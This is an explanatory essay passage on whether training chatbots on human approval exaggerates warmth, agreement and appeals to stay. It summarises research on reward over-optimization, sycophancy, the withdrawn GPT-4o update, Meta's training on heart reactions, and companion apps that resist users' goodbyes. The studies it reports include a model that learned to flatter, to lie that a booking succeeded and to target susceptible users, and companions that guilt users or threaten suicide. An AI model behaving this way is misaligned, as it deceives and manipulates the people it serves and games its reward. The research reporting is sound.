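But the size of the shift depends on β, and developers have to choose a β that also suits the other qualities raters care about. Suppose accuracy varies independently of warmth, and one standard deviation of accuracy adds a full point to the reward. With a β of 0.1, the formula would raise accuracy by ten standard deviations, far beyond anything the starting chatbot produces. A β of 1 would raise accuracy by one standard deviation and warmth by only 0.2 points.

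Training can also strengthen a trait that nobody likes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that under weak optimization a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for preference training.) If clearer answers are also warmer, rewarding clarity will raise warmth. This process cannot amplify a trait that the starting chatbot never shows.

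### When raters prefer a middling level

Now suppose that raters like a warmth of 6.5 best and mark answers down for being either cooler or warmer:

r = −(0.2/2) · (w − 6.5)²

An answer with a warmth of 6 still beats one with a warmth of 5 about 55% of the time, but an answer with a warmth of 7 now does no better than one with a warmth of 6. A developer who compared only answers with a warmth of 5 and 6 could not tell the two cases apart.

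With β at 0.1 again, training multiplies the starting bell curve by another one centred on 6.5. The new mean is a weighted average of the two centres. The starting curve has a weight of 1 (one divided by its variance), and the raters' favourite has a weight of 0.2/β, or 2:

(1 × 5 + 2 × 6.5) / (1 + 2) = 6

Reducing β gives the raters' favourite more weight but never pushes the mean past 6.5. The same training method leads to ever greater warmth in one case and a moderate level in the other because the raters' preferences have different shapes.

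### When the reward model extrapolates

The second result assumes that the reward model has learned where the peak is. But only about 7% of the starting chatbot's answers are warmer than 6.5, so raters seldom see one that is too warm. A simple reward model could learn from their choices that warmer is always better. The best-fitting straight line through the raters' true scores for the starting answers rises by 0.3 for each point of warmth. This table shows the mean warmth after training in all three cases.

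| β | Raters always prefer warmer answers | Raters prefer 6.5, and the reward model reflects this | Raters prefer 6.5, but the reward model always scores warmer answers higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.25 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 6.2 | 11 |

In the last column, a β of 0.2 happens to put the mean exactly at the level raters like best. At 0.1, the mean is as far above that level as it originally was below it, so raters like the answers no better than the original ones. At 0.05, they like the answers much less. The reward model's score keeps rising as β falls.

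Researchers call this reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the standard experiment. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose and then fell while the smaller model's score kept climbing. One of their methods was best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With this method, the gain in the true score closely followed the formula

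d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The last column of the table follows the same kind of curve. If training raises warmth by s points, the raters' true gain is s · (0.3 − 0.1s), which is greatest at 1.5 points and back to zero at 3.

Gao and colleagues think extrapolation causes most of the fall. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

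More data extends the safe range only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the allowed divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Its experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the results closely fit the predicted effect of data. Taken at face value, the formula implies that this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

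Other training methods have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Less capable models also extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found over-optimization in a model trained on medical questions using written marking criteria. The model's score on those criteria kept rising, reaching 72%, but its score on the reference measure peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined.

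Optimizing for a reward model's scores can exaggerate social signals. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of over-optimization to a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly.

Developers can limit the problem by collecting new comparisons as the chatbot changes, because raters then see the answers that have gone too far. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) shows the effect of updating in an experiment where a learned scorer rewarded a chatbot for resembling human experts. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words) with a fixed scorer, but only from 553 to 648 with one that the researchers kept updating. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, repeatedly retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimization, but each round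 brings a smaller improvement.

### How far this resembles peak shift

Like an animal in a peak-shift experiment, a reward model can respond most strongly to something outside the range it learned from. In classic peak shift, the response weakens again further outside that range. A reward model that has learned a straight line instead keeps giving higher scores as the signal gets stronger, more like the rats that kept responding more as a noise got louder.

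A bigger difference is that preference training involves a third party, the reward model. Training searches for the answers that the reward model scores highest, much as an ethologist searches for the stimulus that draws the strongest response from a gull chick. The user takes no part in this search, so an answer can be a supernormal stimulus for the reward model without being one for people.

In over-optimization, the reward model's score rises while the true score falls. If a chatbot gushes because its reward model extrapolated badly, many users should find it off-putting, and the company will hear about it. But a chatbot may also gush because raters preferred more warmth at every level they saw, in which case their ratings won't reveal a problem. Only this second explanation supports the claim that chatbots are supernormal stimuli for people.

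### What companies choose to reward

Besides using paid raters, companies can base the reward on their own users' reactions, or on how often people return and how long they stay. Each of these signals can favour both a good answer and an emotional bond, but not equally.

| Signal | Why a good answer does well | Why a bond does well |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' choices | Raters can check it against guidelines | Warm wording may sway them, but the relationship is not theirs |
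| Users' thumbs-up or hearts | It solved their problem | People show affection to a chatbot they like |
| Retention (whether users return) | People go back to a useful tool | People go back to a friend |
| Session length | It may invite further questions, but a complete answer can end the session | Company has no natural stopping point |

Paid raters are the best placed of these to reward accuracy over warmth, but they have ordinary human biases. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that people like information that supports what they already believe and validation feels good in the short term. They describe sycophancy as a "proxy failure", in which a simple training signal, such as a thumbs-up, diverges from the wellbeing it is supposed to represent.

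The effect of training on ratings also depends on what raters are asked. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, participants found relationship-seeking models more engaging and likeable than relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Training on ratings of helpfulness should therefore be less likely to produce a relationship-seeking chatbot than training on ratings of engagement.

Users who rate their own conversations may reward agreement more than paid raters do. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that someone who writes a message containing a mistake will often prefer an answer that repeats it, whereas an independent rater may not share the mistake. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for a ChatGPT update that it soon withdrew. The company believes that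 this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Meta tested training on user reactions with its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart from the user. About one in a thousand did. The researchers combined the model's score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then compared three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million messages for each.

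| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The new versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the aggressive version began saying things like "bye, sending love!" when nobody was leaving. Training exaggerated the cheerful tone because users rewarded it, and the goodbyes because the reward model treated a sign of a good conversation as a cause of one.

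People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because it feels like a friend, and retention figures don't show which. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that OpenAI cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Han and colleagues found that a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of hearts a user gave on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using Meta's chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

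A company can optimize a chatbot for retention without including retention in the reward. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested a handful of candidates for an update it later withdrew. Users preferred one version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that this version prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, but OpenAI released it anyway. Choosing the most popular of several finished chatbots is a form of best-of-n selection that compares whole models instead of single answers.

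Session length gives the strongest incentive to form a bond. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how the companion app Chai used it. In one version, a reward model learned to predict whether a user would reply to a message or break off. The app then generated several replies each time and sent the one with the highest score. This lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%, without changing the underlying chatbot.

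*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed chatbot conversations, some of them from very heavy users. A message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to flirt and to stay. But a reward model that learns from session length would favour such messages whether or not they cause longer conversations.

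Training on hearts and training on session length can push a chatbot in opposite directions. The versions Meta trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to end conversations, whereas a chatbot trained to prolong sessions would be rewarded for avoiding goodbyes.

### When exaggeration is predictable

Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores predict if a chatbot will become more or less likely to agree with users' mistakes. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply, then generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses higher average scores on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger number made the chatbot agree with the mistake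 more often on those questions and less often on the others.

A developer can expect a trait to grow if the starting chatbot's answers vary in it and answers with more of it score higher. Counting raters' choices does not always show whether they score higher, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many slight preferences. If raters' approval peaks at some level of the trait, the trait should stop growing near that level, provided that raters have seen enough answers on both sides of it and the reward model has learned from them. Without such answers, continued optimization is likely to push the trait past the peak.

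Users' measured preference for relationship-seeking behaviour rises to a peak and then falls, which suggests that training on ratings could keep the behaviour moderate. However, Kirk and colleagues found that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will like it in the long run, so the chatbot could settle at a level that its users later find excessive.

Developers can also penalise agreement during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a chatbot more sycophantic. Applying it requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a chatbot endorses a view only by what it leaves out.

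All these predictions compare a chatbot trained on ratings with the same chatbot before that training, not with a person. A curt chatbot could become warmer and still be less warm than a good friend. But if the chatbot is already as warm as most people, training could make it warmer than them even when raters prefer moderation, because raters' preferred level may still be higher than people usually show.

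## What trained chatbots do: flattery, warmth and appeals to stay

If training on ratings exaggerates agreement, raters should favour answers that agree with the user, and chatbots should agree more as developers optimize harder for raters' choices. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested both predictions in 2023 and found clearer support for the first.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to like it. The assistants also tended to back down from correct answers when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

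The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of raters' choices. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

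Optimizing for these preferences had mixed effects. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, choosing from more answers made the selected one less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But as Claude 2 was trained to score well on the reward model, it became more likely to repeat mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what the user liked. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so its earlier training on ordinary text and example conversations had probably contributed.

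Another test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a flattering answer that persuasively endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may be partly because it gives fuller answers higher scores, since corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the flattering answer. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the flattering answer still scored above the explained correction 45% of the time.

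One weakness of such studies is that agreement is often appropriate. A chatbot that confirms that Canberra is the capital of Australia isn't flattering the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was sound and how far each answer supported it. The study applied this method to three sets of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used, which appears first in the table.

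| Dataset and raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: members of the public | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

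In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in the third, so part of the apparent preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers. By contrast, users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers to their own messages, favoured agreement far more strongly for unsound claims about morals or relationships. People who rate their own conversations may reward agreement more than independent raters do, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't confirm this.

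### Training directly on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changes its behaviour. They trained a small Llama model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds, the model had learned to agree with extreme political opinions, encourage bad decisions and claim that a failed travel booking had gone through.

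The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users do. More worryingly, when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and behaved well with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. Adding safety examples to training did little to reduce the behaviour, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

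Meta's experiment with heart reactions from real users had much milder results, but Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety, and hearts alone would have been a poor guide. Han and colleagues report that the model trained to predict hearts sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

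Chatbots can also learn to agree with users without any human rater. Developers often use a language model to grade answers during training, which requires a written description of a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Although their request did not mention sycophancy, the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

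They then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria. It agreed inappropriately with an average of 39.9% of test messages, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral grader and 36.9% after training on criteria that favoured the opposite values. These effects are small, especially as the researchers had picked values likely to encourage agreement. Among another 20 values, chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

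### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, which it later withdrew. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night, to limit the damage, it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the chatbot, which took about 24 hours.

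OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account a few days later listed the extra reward for thumbs-up ratings as one of several changes, along with others to memory and to the freshness of the model's data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thought that together they might have caused the sycophancy. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs-up reward is a likely but unproven cause.

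OpenAI had released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some of its own testers had doubts. Its automated tests had also looked good, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said it would add one, block launches over personality problems if necessary, give testers' impressions more weight and invite volunteers to try some models earlier.

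The episode supports the prediction that training on approval can exaggerate flattery. It fits less well with the idea that people find flattery irresistible, since user feedback was one of the reasons OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### Warmer models, for several possible reasons

To see whether chatbots have become warmer, Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. Each model answered the same 100 prompts once, and GPT-4.1 graded every answer from 1 to 10 against a written description of the behaviour.

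Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The researchers also placed the models on the scale from their trials, in which they adjusted the warmth of a Llama model by altering its internal activity. The median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the ordinary Llama to the level participants liked best. If developers were following users' approval, they would have had reason to keep making their models warmer.

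But the trend does not show that preference training caused it. Over the same years, developers made models larger, changed the text they learned from and rewrote their instructions. A company may also decide that a friendly assistant will sell. Knox and colleagues list badly chosen training objectives, training data, commercial incentives and a wish to make characters believable as possible causes of harmful traits in companions. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to score each model before and after it.

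The scoring has limits too. Language models wrote the test prompts, and a single language model graded the answers. In a separate study, 297 people confirmed that the Llama model seemed more relationship-seeking as the researchers increased its warmth, but they did not rate the other 100 models.

Written instructions alone can change a model's warmth considerably. When Kirk and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be more relationship-seeking, each full step on their scale raised its score by 1.83 points, about as much as two years of the trend. The same step raised GPT-4o's score by 0.78 points. Users can also change a model's warmth. After the researchers had instructed a model to adopt an extreme style, a simulated user could shift its score by about 4 points by asking it to behave differently, for example "more like a tool".

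A company that gives its chatbot a warmer personality may also make it flatter users more. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted the Llama model from the coldest setting they tested to the warmest, its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. They based the adjustment on examples of warm and cold answers written by language models, not on anyone's ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in Nature which found that training models to be warm can also make them more sycophantic and less accurate.

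### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps also try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular ones. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four messages, and the researchers then sent a scripted goodbye and recorded the companion's reply. No real user wrote these goodbyes, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they rarely disagreed.

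| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Most often, the companion suggested that the user was leaving too soon, with a line such as "You're leaving already?" Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or hinted at something the user would miss. In some, the character physically held the user back. These replies came after only four messages, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

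Flourish, a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave without appealing to them to stay. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps in the table that used these tactics, even though in the 2023 experiments by Irvine and colleagues it selected replies that would prolong conversations. Chai may have changed its methods by 2025, but the ranking doesn't support the idea that training for engagement is the main source of these appeals.

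Appeals to stay may also come from the character being played. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random. A character written as a jealous lover will probably object when the user leaves, whatever the developer rewarded in training. Some of the milder replies are also what a polite host might say to a departing guest, and the study had no human hosts for comparison.

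Few conversations include a goodbye that a companion could answer with an appeal to stay. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations from two chatbots and an earlier experiment and found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of them, though they were more common in long conversations.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether the appeals work. They asked 1,161 American adults to talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a friendly farewell from the chatbot, people stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other appeals kept them between 42 and 63 seconds.

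The teaser kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and the appeals also provoked anger, which led people to write more. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. A companion can therefore hold someone's attention for a while without offering anything more attractive than a human friend would. These appeals are thus a poor example of a supernormal stimulus, although they may still be a good reason to regulate the apps.

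Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 also shared parts of their chat histories. Six of the 16 had formed the relationship with a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, so the behaviour they describe is not confined to companion apps.

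The participants described companions that ended nearly every message with another question, asked for reassurance or became jealous. One man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. But a Replika companion told another participant that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, then added that she would always have it in the meantime.

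In the most disturbing case, a companion threatened suicide when the user tried to end the relationship. Another user had created the companion on Character.AI and based it on a mentally ill character from a book. That persona may explain the threat better than preference training does, but the company still allowed its model to play the part that way.

Chen and Hiniker attribute such behaviour to design choices made for profit. Their interviews show how it feels to users, but they did not examine how any company trained or instructed its model. They also could not estimate how common the behaviour is, because they interviewed only 16 volunteers, most of them recruited through online communities or public posts.

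### How much models differ

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published a comparison of 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They used 3,298 messages designed to get a chatbot to agree with a doubtful claim. A language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human judges on 92% of the 299 answers checked.

The models agreed inappropriately with between 0.18% and 47.88% of the messages, with some Claude models near the bottom of that range. The results come from a stress test, so they don't show how often the models flatter people in everyday use, and the newest of the 14 models was several months old when the study appeared. Still, companies that all use some form of preference training have ended up with very different levels of flattery. Shapira and colleagues offer one possible reason. In their mathematical account, a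 model that is confident of its answer whatever the user believes produces hardly any sycophantic answers for training to amplify.

On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages whose writers seemed open to it.

Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. It rose in all 14 models, by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus but by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone did not cause the rise.

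OpenAI noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The Meta study provides some evidence, although its profiles described invented people and were more explicit than the notes a real chatbot might keep. This matters for AI companions because remembering the user is part of what makes them feel like friends. A developer could train a model to resist flattery, then lose some of the benefit by adding memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for factual correction.

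### How far the third premise holds

The third premise of the argument about AI companions is that training on people's approval pushes chatbots to show more agreement, warmth and attention than a person would. Such training does push chatbots towards agreement in some conditions. Raters slightly prefer agreement, more so in some settings than in others, and at Meta and probably at OpenAI, rewarding users' reactions has made chatbots effusive. Developers can resist this push, as the lowest scores among the 14 models show. The evidence on warmth and appeals to stay is weaker, because it shows that chatbots behave this way but doesn't trace the behaviour to training on approval.

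The larger gap is the lack of a comparison with people. Kirk and colleagues compared models with one another, and De Freitas and colleagues compared apps. Neither team asked people to answer the same messages, and nor did Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A better test would collect replies from the user's friends, from a model before preference training and from the same model afterwards, then have judges score them without knowing the source of each.

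## How people respond to warmer chatbots over time

A chatbot that is warmer or more agreeable than any person is a supernormal stimulus only if people respond to the excess, and they might instead ignore it or tire of it. Kirk and colleagues measured this response in two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults, in which they varied the warmth of a single chatbot.

### The two trials

The chatbot was the adjustable Llama model described in the previous section, set to one of five strengths of relationship-seeking behaviour. At 0 it behaved as Meta had trained it. At +0.5 and +1 it was warmer, and at −0.5 and −1 it was colder and more formal. Unlike a model that follows written instructions, it kept its style when a simulated user asked for a different one. Its score moved by less than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale.

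In the main trial, the 2,028 adults from the UK survey described earlier signed up to talk with the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used the chatbot at only one strength. The researchers also randomly assigned half of them to discuss emotional and personal topics, such as health or relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy. Independently of topic, half had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end.

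The second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. This trial helps separate the effects of repeated conversations from those of a single conversation.

### Appeal that peaks and fades

Participants answered most questions on scales from 0 to 100. This table compares people in the main trial who had either of the two warm versions with those who had either of the two cold ones.

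| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
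| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |

Most of these differences are modest, and they might have been smaller against an ordinary assistant, because the cold versions were colder than the model's default. The adjustment that makes the model warmer also makes it more sycophantic, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the appeal came from friendliness and how much from agreement.

The averages also don't show that responses peaked at +0.5. Participants found the chatbot most engaging at that level and less so at +1. Their attachment, sense of having a friend and interest in future AI companionship were also highest at +0.5.

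In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so people were tiring of the warm versions about as fast as they were getting used to the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings showed no such change.

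Because of this decline, Kirk and colleagues warn that short-term ratings overestimate lasting approval. The warm versions' advantage in the first session was almost three times what remained a month later. Participants still found the warm versions more engaging at the end, but the trial was too short to show whether that would eventually reverse.

### Attachment without better health

Every Friday, participants reported how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness grew by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Over the same month, they felt less and less understood by it, and this decline was also faster with warmer versions. In a good friendship or marriage, excitement often fades as attachment deepens, but the two people usually come to understand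 each other better.

When the study ended, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds were twice as high as in a separate trial with a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Overall, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of these goodbyes may have been simple politeness.

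People were in a slightly better mood immediately after talking to the warm versions than after talking to the cold ones, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over the month. The warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (anxiety, depression and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social ties).

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to emotional topics finished with worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, but the difference was very small (0.06 standard deviations). Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the politics group had improved while the emotional group had stayed about the same, which would mean that discussing emotional topics with a chatbot did no harm.

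Memory, which many companion apps advertise, had surprisingly little effect. Participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory moved their view of it from tool towards friend by only 3 points, about a fifth of the effect of warmth. Even when the chatbots had no memory, participants thought the warm versions remembered more about them than the cold ones did.

### Liking less, wanting more

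Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose enjoyment of the chatbot fell while their drive to return to it grew. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable each person found the chatbot, and wanting by the Friday question about sadness. Across all versions of the chatbot, they estimated that both liking and wanting rose over the month in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the chatbot more but want it less. The remaining 23.0% came to want it more but like it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence.

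This last pattern was more common with the warm versions. Roughly 25% of people who had a warm version showed it, compared with 21% of those who had a cold one, a difference of one person in every 23. The gap was wider between people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version and people who discussed politics with a cold one, at about 27% compared with 18%, or one person in every 11.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The researchers classified people by the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking counted as much as a large one. Liking also tended to fall with the warm versions and rise with the cold ones, which would put more users of the warm versions into this group even if warmth had no effect on wanting. Sadness is also only an indirect measure of wanting. Participants were earning £12 an hour, so some may have been sorry to lose the income, although that would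 apply equally to all versions. A better test would be whether people came back to the chatbot without being paid.

### Comparisons with a human partner

Neither trial included a human partner, so neither could test whether people respond more strongly to a chatbot than to a person. Other studies have made parts of that comparison.

There is now evidence that chatbots agree with users more than people do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models requests for personal advice that people had already answered. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies. A close friend might affirm the user more often than either, so the gap between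 a chatbot and a friend could be smaller.

The best evidence that people can respond more strongly to AI than to other people concerns closeness. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students answered a series of increasingly personal questions and read a partner's answers to the same ones, a procedure psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Some partners were real students, and others were fictional students whose answers came from PaLM 2, an older Google model. Participants felt closer to the fictional students than to the real ones when the questions were emotional and they believed their partner was human.

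The model's answers contained more self-disclosure, which seems to explain the difference. This is close to the evidence needed for a supernormal stimulus, because the researchers measured self-disclosure separately from people's response and found more of both. It also changes the earlier impression that chatbots only match people on self-disclosure.

But the advantage depended on deceiving participants into thinking the AI was human. Those who thought they were dealing with an AI felt less close to it and wrote shorter answers. Users of AI companions usually know what they are talking to, unlike a gull chick, which can't be told that the striped rod is not its parent. The experiment also differed from a conversation because the researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, so no partner, human or AI, could react to what a participant wrote.

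In live conversations, chatbots have at best done as well as people. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues built a caring chatbot called Jessie on GPT-3. People felt less lonely after a 15-minute conversation with it, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that the improvement was about as large as after talking to another person. Another group talked with the chatbot every day for a week and also reported feeling less lonely.

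Over a longer period, texting a person eased loneliness more than chatting with a chatbot did. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow student they had not chosen, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence in a journal. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, but by only about 2% among those who used the chatbot or the journal.

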